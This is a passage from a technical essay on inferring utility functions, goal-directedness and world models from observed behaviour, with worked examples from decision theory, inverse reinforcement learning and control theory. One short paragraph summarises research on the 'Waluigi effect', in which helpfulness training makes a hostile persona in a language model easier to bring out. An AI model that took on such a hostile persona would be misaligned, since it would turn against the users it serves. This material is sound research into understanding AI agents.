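Always picking B, which has utility 1, scores zero because choosing at random has the same expected utility. C scores as high as A because the measure also allows negative β. An agent that reliably gets the worst outcome is as unlikely to be acting by accident as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this could give worse-than-random policies a negative score.

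We can also measure achievement more directly, by the smallest divergence from the default distribution over outcomes that reaches a given expected utility. With default probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, reaching A's expected utility takes 6.64 bits and reaching B's takes 1.84. B's figure is below its outcome count of 3.32 because a lottery with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34 has the same expected utility as getting B for certain and is closer to the default. A drawback is that a lottery's score is no longer the average of its prizes' scores.

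These measures no longer depend on α, but they still depend on the baseline. If we list three ways for the mouse to move away from the cheese instead of one, it has four actions instead of two, and always finding the cheese scores 2 bits instead of 1. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition used by MacDermott and colleagues on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible.

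## Inferring a utility function from behaviour

Reversing the conversion would let an observer infer a system's utility function from nothing more than how often it produces each outcome. Ortega and Braun proved in 2009 that, under three assumptions, probabilities determine utilities up to a choice of unit. However, one of these assumptions presupposes most of what the observer is trying to infer.

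### Reading desires off probabilities

Let r(x|y) be the reward of event x once y has happened. Ortega and Braun require three things of it:

- Every reward is a real number.
- Rewards add up. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given coffee.
- One event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

Their Theorem 1 states that the only such function is

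r(x|y) = k ln Pr(x|y), with k positive.

The third requirement implies that equally probable events have equal rewards, so the reward is an increasing function g of probability alone. The second requirement implies that a run of n events, each with probability p given those before it, has n times the reward of a single such event, so g(pⁿ) = n g(p). For example, three heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/8, so g(1/8) = 3g(1/2).

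Other probabilities fall between such powers. Five events of probability 1/3 have a joint probability of 1/243, which lies between 1/256 and 1/128, so g(1/3) is between 1.4 and 1.6 times g(1/2). Using 100 such events narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59. The limit is ln(1/3)/ln(1/2) ≈ 1.585, and only a multiple of the logarithm gives the right ratio for every pair of probabilities. The argument needs an unlimited number of repeatable events, so the theorem assumes a richer space than A, B and C alone.

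The function ln q satisfies the first two requirements for any distribution q with positive probabilities, including the target distribution of an agent that never gets what it wants. Only the third requirement ties q to what actually happens. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, call this a "teleological" interpretation, on which "A is more probable than B because A is more desirable than B."

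Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The theorem assigns a reward of −13.8 to winning and almost 0 to losing, which implies that the buyer prefers to lose. The 2010 paper distinguishes a system's propensities, which govern its output, from its plausibilities, which describe the input it expects. The premise that a system prefers more probable outcomes is more believable for propensities, because a system has some control over its own output, but the theorem treats both alike.

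A system that satisfies the premise need not maximise the utility inferred from its behaviour. A system that produces A, B and C in the target's proportions would get higher expected utility, as measured by its inferred utilities, if it always produced A. The 2010 paper proves that a system's own distribution maximises expected utility plus a bonus for entropy, so the inferred utility function describes a system that minimises divergence from the target.

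### The reward for predicting well

Theorem 3 of the 2009 paper concerns an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. The agent has one probability distribution over the whole exchange, covering both the actions it will take and the observations it expects, and its reward for a history is the logarithm of that history's probability. The actual histories depend on the agent's action probabilities and the environment's observation probabilities. Averaging the reward over them gives

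expected reward = −(entropy of actions) − (entropy of observations) − KL(environment‖predictions).

This is the negative cross-entropy of the actual exchange relative to the agent's own distribution. In Ortega and Braun's first example, an agent guesses the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. After t tosses with n heads, it predicts heads with probability (n + 1)/(t + 2). It always guesses the side it thinks more likely, so its actions have no entropy.

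| Tosses seen | Predicted chance of heads | Entropy of coin (nats) | Divergence (nats) | Expected reward for next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| 10, with 9 heads | 0.833 | 0.325 | 0.018 | −0.343 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |

Ortega and Braun conclude that an agent performs better when it models its environment better. That is true for this reward, but the reward does not depend on whether the guesses are right. An agent that made the same predictions but always guessed the less likely side would have the same expected reward, because its actions would be just as predictable.

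The second example is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both simulated players learn from experience and end up playing at random. Each player then gives each of the four possible results a probability of ¼ and hence a reward of −1.386. The inferred reward is the same for a win as for a loss, although the players' rules for choosing moves were designed to win.

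### What choices leave undetermined

Ortega and Braun's conversion applies to any random process. A rock rolling down a hillside might stop at the bottom (A) with probability 0.665, on a ledge (B) with probability 0.245 and near the top (C) with probability 0.090. The conversion assigns these outcomes utilities of 2, 1 and 0, up to an additive constant, the same as for the agent in the running example.

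The choices of a person or machine provide better evidence, but they may still fit many utility functions. An agent that always picks A over B and C could have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for the three options, or 2, 0 and 1, or 5, 4.9 and −1000, or it could be indifferent among them. Offering it a choice between B and C reveals their order, and lotteries reveal the gaps. If the agent prefers B to a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of A and C otherwise, but prefers the lottery when the chance of A is 60 per cent, then B's utility lies between 40 and 60 per cent of the way from C's to A's. Each further well-chosen lottery halves this range.

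The method works only if the observer knows what the agent believes. The agent in the earlier example took a gamble between A and C because it wrongly believed that A had a probability of 0.8. An observer who knew only the true probability, 0.3, would conclude that B's utility is at most 0.6, when it is 1. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees the whole state of its environment, chooses optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer is free to design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

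An observer who knows the form of the noise in an agent's choices can infer the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities without using lotteries. Suppose an agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(αu), and over many trials it picks A, B and C with frequencies 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithm of the ratio of A's frequency to B's is 1, and so is the logarithm of the ratio of B's to C's, so B's utility is halfway between the other two. The unit remains unknown, because utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with α = 1 predict the same frequencies as 20, 10 and 0 with α = 0.1. The observer therefore can't tell whether the agent has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

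A wrong assumption about the noise also distorts the inferred gaps in utility. Suppose the agent picks its favourite, A, 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly between B and C. An observer who assumed the exponential form would infer that the agent is indifferent between B and C, even if it prefers one to the other.

In problems with several steps, the timing of rewards is ambiguous too. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy, assuming the exponential form with α = 1. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), the reward at each step must be

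ln π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ν is any function of state and time that is zero at the end. Different choices of ν shift reward between one step and the next without changing behaviour. Researchers call this potential shaping.

For example, suppose a left door leads to a red room and a right door leads to a blue room. Each room has one exit, and there is no discounting. An agent takes the left door 73.1 per cent of the time. Each of these three reward functions explains its behaviour, with all unlisted rewards equal to 0.

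| Rewards | Chance of left door | Chance of left door if the rooms swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for taking the left door | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1 for leaving the red room | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 11 for taking the left door, −10 for leaving the red room | 0.731 | nearly 1 |

Watching the agent for longer in the original building wouldn't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour identifies rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to events that have probability zero under the agent's policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses a least-squares rule to select one reward function from those that fit, and proves guarantees for recovering it. The rule makes the answer unique but doesn't show that the agent has that reward function. This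 matters because one reason to infer rewards, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) explains, is to forecast behaviour, possibly in a different environment.

### The triviality objection

If utility may depend on anything, including the system's own actions, then every possible record of behaviour fits some utility function. We can assign 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. For example, an agent that always picks B from the options A, B and C maximises a utility function that assigns them 0, 1 and 0. According to the triviality objection, we learn nothing about a particular system from the claim that it maximises utility if that claim is true of every system.

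One reply limits what u may depend on. Suppose a machine moves from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, although it could stay where it is each time. If each move reflects a preference for the new state, the machine cannot be maximising a utility function over states, because B would have to be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C. It is trivially true, however, that the machine maximises some utility function over moves.

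MacDermott and colleagues take this approach. In addition to their measure for a known utility function, they define one for a chosen set of variables, which is the highest score under any utility function over those variables. In the running example, always picking B scored zero when B's utility was known to be 1. The table shows the results when the utility function is unknown.

| Behaviour | Any utility over A, B and C (bits) | Utility depends only on whether the outcome is A (bits) |
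|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Always picks B | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Always picks C | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 0 |

With no restriction, every fixed choice gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. The restriction in the last column distinguishes A from the others, but the observer has to decide that A is what matters. A system that pursues something the observer hasn't thought to measure can get a misleadingly low score.

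They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks towards a goal beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it off course. When they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell. They then widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured agents that behaved optimally. The score for the true reward fell, because an easier task provides less evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because an optimal agent walks to the nearest goal squares and so behaves like an agent rewarded only for reaching those squares.

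The measure can't reliably separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects a target only through intermediate variables, it scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore also appear to have goals for tomorrow.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* tests the definition with three odd cases. In the first, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. The second replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move, and the third replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour in each case, and the paper argues that the definition may then count any behaviour as directed at the goal. But the measure gives zero in all three if we model them in the obvious way. MacDermott and colleagues interpret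 the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and zero is the right amount when nothing the system does affects the result.

The paper's argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, food in general or only the protein. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. No score based on behaviour can distinguish two goals that lead to the same actions in every situation observed. The paper also considers two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other must work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and modelling what each thinks the other will do soon requires too much computation. The paper concludes that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

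### Short descriptions

A second reply to the triviality objection is to accept a utility function only if it is short. "Win the game" is far shorter than a list of a chess program's moves in every position, so we learn something from it that we don't learn from the list. But a limit on length alone excludes very little. We can take the shortest program that reproduces a system's behaviour and add a line that gives utility 1 to whatever the program outputs and 0 to anything else. The resulting utility function is only slightly longer than that program.

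We therefore have to require that the utility function be much shorter than any direct description of the behaviour. Even then, it may describe something other than the system's goals. For example, a neural network computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For any set of activations, we can add up the squared differences between each layer's activations and those the network's weights would compute from the layer before. This sum, an energy function, is zero exactly when the activations are those of a normal run on the given input. Its negative is a utility function that the network always maximises, and writing it down takes little more than the weights themselves.

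This utility function is defined over activations, so it doesn't identify what a character wants. If a language model plays a character who wants to sell a house, and then one who wants to stop the sale, the energy function is the same for both. A more compact approximation would not solve this problem, since a formula can predict activations very well without including terms for houses, sales or anything else a character might want.

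Preferring reward functions with few non-zero entries doesn't identify a single reward function in the two-door example either. It rules out the third explanation, which has rewards of 11 and −10, but it doesn't distinguish a reward for taking the left door from a reward for leaving the red room, because each has one non-zero entry.

### Changed environments

Swapping the rooms does distinguish the three explanations, which suggests a third reply, that a utility function is informative if it still predicts what the system does after the environment changes. This test can be demanding, as the rock shows. "Lower is better" is short, doesn't refer to the rock's actions and correctly predicts where the rock will go on many slopes. It fails if the rock lands in a hollow with a low rim, because the rock stays there, while something that wanted to reach the valley and could climb would go over the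 rim.

Arghal and colleagues applied tests of this kind to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it to reach a goal square in mazes written as text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or exchanging its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. We would expect these results if the model was trying to reach the goal.

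Removing the door made the key useless, but the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. The model might attach some value to keys, or it might believe that keys usually turn out to be necessary, and these choices fit either explanation.

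Arghal and colleagues therefore also examined the model's activations. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations and found a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. With probes, an observer can compare a move with both the real maze and the one the model appears to represent, which helps to separate mistaken beliefs from unusual goals.

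Even when an AI system's utility function is known, not knowing its beliefs limits how well its behaviour can be predicted. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system maximises an observed utility between 0 and 1 and acts on a causal model of the world. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. They ask whether an observer with unlimited data from that environment can rule out any of the system's possible decisions in a new environment.

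In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and utility is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards. A blood-pressure variable Z equals 1 for 40 per cent of patients. A new environment adds a drug that sets Z to 1 for everyone. Two causal models fit all the original data but make different predictions about the drug.

| | Treatment 0: chance of health | Treatment 1: chance of health |
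|---|---|---|
| Original environment, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Among patients whose Z is naturally 1, the data show that treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond if the drug changed their Z, so the models can differ on this. If patients whose Z is naturally 1 made up more than two thirds of the population, with the same success rates, treatment 1 would have to be better on average, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

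Bellot and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for interventions that fix variables at known values. The condition is exact, in that whenever it fails, there are two models that fit all the data but imply different best decisions. The next table shows the possible range of the AI system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Possible advantage of treatment 1 |
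|---|---|
| Beliefs about the original environment are exact | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Those beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of distance between distributions | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI system maximises a proxy that indicates health in at least 90% of cases where the patient is healthy | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI system knows that Z's causes have changed, but not how | −1 to 1 |

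The last row is an instance of a theorem. If the AI system knows that some part of the environment has changed but has no information about how, we can't rule out any decision it might make, however much of its earlier behaviour we have observed. Data from several environments and knowledge of the causal structure each narrow the range of possible decisions.

These results concern the worst case over all models that fit the data. An observer with good reason to think some models more likely than others could still make probabilistic forecasts. But the results show that testing a utility function by its predictions of behaviour in new environments also tests assumptions about beliefs. If a prediction fails, either the utility function or those assumptions may be wrong.

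### Agents defined by log-probability

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) also identify probability with desire. They define an agent as a distribution P over a finite set of outcomes and its utility as ln P. They justify this by noting that developers usually train neural networks to maximise the average log-probability of the training data.

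The theory concerns when several agents benefit from combining into one. Lee and colleagues combine them by logarithmic pooling, which raises each agent's distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and normalises the product. This is equivalent to averaging the agents' utilities with the same weights and converting the average into a distribution. An agent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

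With two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit. If they favour the same outcome, the pool gives it a lower probability than the agent who favours it more does. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, both can gain. For example, suppose one agent gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the other gives them 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Because the agents' probabilities for B and C are swapped, they always have the same expected utility in this table.

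| Distribution of outcomes | Expected utility of each agent (nats) |
|---|---|
| Each agent's own distribution | −0.358 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights (0.9375, 0.03125, 0.03125) | −0.318 |
| Plain average (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.445 |
| A for certain | −0.105 |

The agents gain from logarithmic pooling because it makes their shared favourite more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that a plain weighted average can never benefit some agents without harming others. The last row is a problem, though, because if either agent really had the utility ln P and could choose its own distribution, it would make A certain and would not need a partner. The comparison assumes that an agent acting alone reproduces P, as a divergence minimiser would.

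Training doesn't justify this assumption, because it fits the network's probabilities to text that people wrote, whereas the theory averages over outcomes that the combined agent produces. This kind of training rewards a network for assigning high probability to human text, whether or not the network tends to seek outcomes to which it assigns high probability.

The outcome distribution alone also can't identify the agents inside a system. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with positive probabilities is the logarithmic pool of any number of distinct agents, from two upwards. The target in the running example, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, is an equal-weight pool of an agent with utilities 4, 0 and 0 and another with 0, 2 and 0. It is also an equal-weight pool of agents with utilities 3, 2 and 0 and 1, 0 and 0. These decompositions need not benefit every member, so requiring mutual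 benefit excludes some of them.

Lee and colleagues use the theory to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make a hostile persona easier to bring out. They prove that opposing components must gain weight if a benevolent component gains enough weight, no other component on the benevolent side loses weight, and the overall distribution barely changes. They describe this as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such components in any particular model.

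## Inferring a world model from successful steering

In Wentworth's set-up, neither distribution is the optimiser's own model of the world, and there need not be an optimiser at all. In the discussion of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, the commenter pchvykov, who had published a paper on spontaneous organisation in complex systems, compared cases without an optimiser to a house that somehow builds itself. An observer who has shown only that a process lowers cross-entropy therefore needs a further premise to conclude that the process contains a model of the world.

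### The theorem Wentworth hoped for

In the same comments, Thomas Kwa, first author of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, described the theorem that Wentworth's essays are meant to lead to. Under this theorem, a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process, and the probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or optimises harder. Kwa called this a selection theorem, meaning a result about the kind of system that tends to emerge when training or evolution selects for some behaviour.

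The theorem is hard to prove because it must draw a conclusion about structure from a premise about behaviour. A designer could search for the best response to every situation, write the answers in a table and build a machine that only looks them up. The machine would steer as well as the designer without doing any search. A limit on size would rule out most such tables, since a table for 20 yes-or-no inputs needs about a million entries and one for 300 needs more than 10^90. A proof would have to use some such limit or show that selection rarely produces tables.

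Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who found a precise statement and proved it before Wentworth did, or who disproved it and proved a well-motivated weaker version. The prize was to fall to zero over about twelve months, which have now passed. When someone asked for news, Kwa pointed to a clarification by Wentworth and said he had heard that the offer might move to Superlinear, a prize site. He reported no proof. The general question of how far successful behaviour requires an internal representation of the world is still open, and it is the starting point of *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026).

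### Trading information for entropy

An older theorem from control theory gives a weaker conclusion, that a sufficiently successful controller must have information about the system it controls. The measure of information is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action,

I(state; action) = H(state) + H(action) − H(state, action),

where the last term is the entropy of the pair. It equals the average drop in an observer's uncertainty about the state when the observer learns the action, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and an agent presses one of two buttons. If it always presses the button that matches the switch, the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If it presses the matching button 80 per cent of the time, the figure is 0.28 bits.

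The theorem appears in a letter from 2000 by Touchette and Lloyd, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*. They compare controllers that act without regard to the system's state, which we can call blind, with controllers that observe it first. For any controller,

(entropy reduction) ≤ (best blind reduction) + I(state; action).

The best blind reduction is the largest entropy reduction that any blind controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of entropy removed beyond that requires at least one bit of information.

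Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, a blind controller removes no entropy, because the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A controller that sees the state and flips only the 1s always ends with 0. It removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. Adding a third action that resets either state to 0 would let a blind controller remove the full bit, so success would no longer imply that the controller had any information about the state.

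The proof rests on an observation that Touchette and Lloyd develop in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Consider only the occasions on which an observing controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it does the same as a blind controller that always takes that action, starting from a narrower range of states. Its entropy reduction there can't exceed the best blind reduction. Averaging over the actions gives

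H(state | action) − H(outcome | action) ≤ (best blind reduction).

Replacing H(state | action) with H(state) adds I(state; action) to the left side. Replacing H(outcome | action) with H(outcome) cannot increase that side, because knowing the action never makes the outcome less predictable on average. The theorem follows.

The locks below, each with 32 possible settings, show how much can be inferred from the inequality. The first lock resets to zero when the code entered matches its current setting, and a wrong code does nothing. The agent sees the first four of the setting's five binary digits and guesses that the last is 1. In the second lock, a wrong code changes the setting to one of the 31 non-zero settings at random. This lock starts at one of two settings with equal probability, and the agent sees which.

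| System | Entropy reduction (bits) | Best blind reduction | Information the theorem requires | Information the agent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip or leave | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reset to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First lock | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Second lock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first lock, the theorem detects less than a third of the information. The second lock shows why the baseline has to allow any starting distribution. A blind agent facing the same two settings would guess wrong half the time and raise the entropy by 2.48 bits. If we used that increase as the baseline, the inequality would require the agent to have 3.48 bits of information, when 1 bit is enough to succeed.

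Touchette and Lloyd also apply the theorem to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about the system's position, that uncertainty grows by one bit per step under a blind controller. A controller that keeps the system in place must therefore measure at least one bit per step. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions.

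### Why cross-entropy gives an empty version

Entropy doesn't depend on how good the outcomes are. An agent that always gets C, the worst outcome in the running example, reduces entropy as much as one that always gets A. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy. Because utility corresponds to code length, the obvious fix is to measure the fall in cross-entropy to the target, which is α times the gain in expected utility. In *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, the research group Dovetail suggested a version of the theorem for changes in utility as a project, along with a version for several time steps.

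The direct version of the inequality never requires any information, because no observing agent can beat the blind baseline. Every combination of a starting state and an action has some average gain in utility, and any policy's gain is a weighted average of these, so it can't exceed the largest one. A blind policy can achieve that largest gain, because the baseline lets it start from the best state with certainty and always take the best action there.

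Suppose an agent has outcome C and can replace it with A by pressing the button that matches a hidden switch, while the other button changes nothing. An agent that sees the switch gains 2 units of utility. A blind agent that always presses "up" also gains 2 units if we are free to assume that the switch is always up. Because entropy, unlike expected utility, is not linear in the probabilities, the same assumption can't explain a reduction in entropy: a starting state that is certain has no entropy to remove.

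### A copy that cannot look

We can close the loophole by keeping the agent's real starting distribution and comparing the agent with a blindfolded copy of itself. The copy takes each action as often as the agent does, but chooses without regard to the state. The KL divergence from the agent's joint distribution of states and actions to the copy's is exactly I(state; action). The same laws then turn states and actions into outcomes in both cases, and passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them. Therefore

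KL(agent's outcomes ‖ copy's outcomes) ≤ I(state; action).

Maxwell's demon, which Touchette and Lloyd cite as an early case of using information to reduce entropy, is a natural test. The demon controls a small door between two halves of a box of gas, and gathers all n molecules in the right half by choosing when to open it. A copy that opened the door equally often without looking would leave each molecule equally likely to be on either side, so all n would be on the right with probability 2^(−n). The divergence is therefore n bits, and the demon's actions must share at least n bits of information with the state of the gas.

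This inequality also gives a version for utility. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their divergence in nats. A difference in expected utility is at most that distance times the range R between the highest and lowest utility. If the agent's expected utility exceeds the copy's by d, then

I(state; action) ≥ 2(d/R)² nats.

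In the switch example, the range is 2 and the copy has an expected utility of 1.

| How often the agent presses the matching button | Expected utility | Lead over the copy | Information required (nats) | Information used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.193 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inverse temperature cancels because multiplying utility by α multiplies d and R equally. An observer who doesn't know how often the agent takes each action can replace the copy with the best blind policy from the same starting distribution. The agent's lead over that policy is never larger than its lead over the copy, so the bound still holds but may be weaker.

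To do the calculation, the observer needs to know the starting distribution, the effects of each action and the utility function, as well as the agent's successes. The utility function is the hardest of these to infer from behaviour, and an observer who fits it to the agent's successes afterwards will overstate d.

### Steering towards a goal distribution

Another approach keeps the logarithm and replaces utility with a goal distribution g over outcomes. For each starting state, we measure the divergence from the goal to the outcomes that the policy produces from that state. The policy's loss is the average,

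L = average over states of KL(g ‖ outcomes from that state).

The goal is the first argument of the cross-entropy here, whereas the agent's distribution is the first argument in the cross-entropy that matches expected utility. With this order, a policy has infinite loss if there is some state from which it never produces an outcome that the goal includes.

Suppose a policy has zero loss, so that its outcomes follow g from every state. The blindfolded copy's loss is then the average divergence from the agent's outcomes to the copy's, state by state, and this can't exceed the mutual information. The best blind policy does at least as well as the copy. If L* is its loss, then

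I(state; action) ≥ L* whenever L = 0.

For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one when it is dry. Staying at home counts as failure. The goal is to succeed with certainty, so the loss is the average of −ln(chance of success). Without information about the weather, the best policy is to toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of ln 2. An agent that succeeds every day must therefore have at least 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, of information about the weather.

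Always carrying the umbrella succeeds as often as tossing the coin, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent between them. Under the logarithmic loss, always carrying the umbrella is infinitely worse because it never succeeds on a dry day. The blind baseline is informative because the loss penalises this kind of failure so severely.

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem doesn't show that the agent has information in this example. A blind agent that always stays at home makes the outcome certain, which removes the whole bit of entropy in the weather. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of days leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about success, so it removes less entropy than the blind agent.

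When the agent sometimes fails, we can't simply subtract its loss from L*. At a 99 per cent success rate in both kinds of weather, the loss is 0.010 nats, and subtracting it would require 0.683 nats of information. An agent can achieve this rate with 0.637. The bound needs a correction, which is easy to find when the goal is certain success and the agent fails with the same probability e in every state:

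I(state; action) ≥ (1 − e)L* − h(e), where h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

The bound comes from writing out the divergence between the agent's and the copy's chances of success in each state, dropping the positive term for failures, and averaging over states. With e = 0.01, the bound is 0.630 nats, slightly below the true minimum. As e approaches zero, the correction disappears.

Fault repair is a richer example. A service breaks down in four ways, and a technician has three remedies.

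| Fault | Probability | Remedies that work | Success rate of the best blind policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Restart | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Restart or patch | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Patch | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Replace | 0.1 |

The best blind policy restarts with probability 0.6, patches with probability 0.3 and replaces with probability 0.1. Its loss is 0.707 nats, so a technician who always repairs the fault must have at least 1.02 bits of information about it. This bound is exact, because a technician who treats fault 2 by restarting two thirds of the time and patching otherwise needs no more than that. If repairs fail 1 per cent of the time whatever the fault, the corrected bound is 0.93 bits.

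A perfect technician removes all 1.85 bits of the faults' entropy. If a wrong remedy leaves the fault unchanged and no remedy harms a working service, a blind technician who always restarts can remove up to 1.58 bits, which happens when the service is equally likely to start out working, with fault 1 or with fault 2. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem therefore requires the perfect technician to have only 0.26 bits of information about the fault (the difference before rounding).

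The goal distribution we use to infer a world model differs from the target distribution of an expected utility maximiser. In the running example, an agent that always gets A has infinite loss relative to the target. To infer information from its success, we should set the goal to A for certain and ask how often a blind agent could have achieved that. An agent can also have zero loss relative to the target without any information, if some lottery delivers exactly the target proportions in every state and the agent always picks it.

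### How much of a model the information amounts to

Mutual information between state and action measures how well the action tracks the state. It doesn't distinguish a sensor wired to a motor from an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions. An umbrella that opened by itself when its fabric became damp could share the full bit of information with the weather, but few people would say it has a model of the world.

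The number of actions also limits what a single choice can reveal. An agent choosing between two actions can't show more than one bit of information, however much it knows. A meteorologist who consults a detailed simulation and a walker who puts a hand out of the window may both always choose correctly whether to take an umbrella, and each shows one bit.

Harwood and colleagues measure how much information a policy gives about the rules of the environment, rather than its current state. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and assume a uniform prior over the unknown probabilities of moving between states. They prove that if a deterministic policy is optimal for some non-constant reward function, observing it gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For example, with 10 states and 4 actions, the policy gives 20 bits.

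The number follows from a symmetry in the prior. Swapping the action labels in any state gives another environment that is equally likely, and the same swap turns the first environment's optimal policy into the second's. All mⁿ deterministic policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal provides log(mⁿ) bits. This doesn't depend on which reward function the policy maximises. An agent that reliably brings about the worst outcomes conveys just as much information, because its policy is optimal for the negated reward.

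Twenty bits is far less than a full description of the environment, which would specify every transition probability. The theorem also doesn't specify what form the information takes. A table with the right action for each of the 10 states contains all 20 bits, but a system that uses the table might be unable to predict what any action will do.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to many goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. To perform better or achieve more complex goals, an agent needs a more accurate model.

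An agent's choices between goals can reveal its predictions. Suppose a button works with some fixed probability. An observer asks the agent to choose between two goals, "at most k successes in 100 presses" and "more than k successes", for different values of k. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 30, it is acting on an estimate of about 0.3 for the button's probability. The observer couldn't have learned this estimate by giving the agent either goal alone.

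This supplies a premise that the correspondence lacks. A single utility function converts into a single target, which an agent may be able to reach with a fixed set of reflexes. An agent that is given one target after another and reaches most of them needs something that stays the same while the targets change, most likely knowledge of how the environment works. But a model that an observer can extract from a policy's responses need not exist as a separate component of the agent. The responses also don't show that the agent searches through possible plans, which is the other half of what Wentworth wanted to prove.

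### Planning as inference from a target

In *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors (+ Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations)*, Ruthenis compares planning with inference, starting with an agent that already has a causal model rather than inferring the model from successful steering. If planning is inference that runs backwards from a target distribution instead of from evidence, results about inference may carry over to planning.

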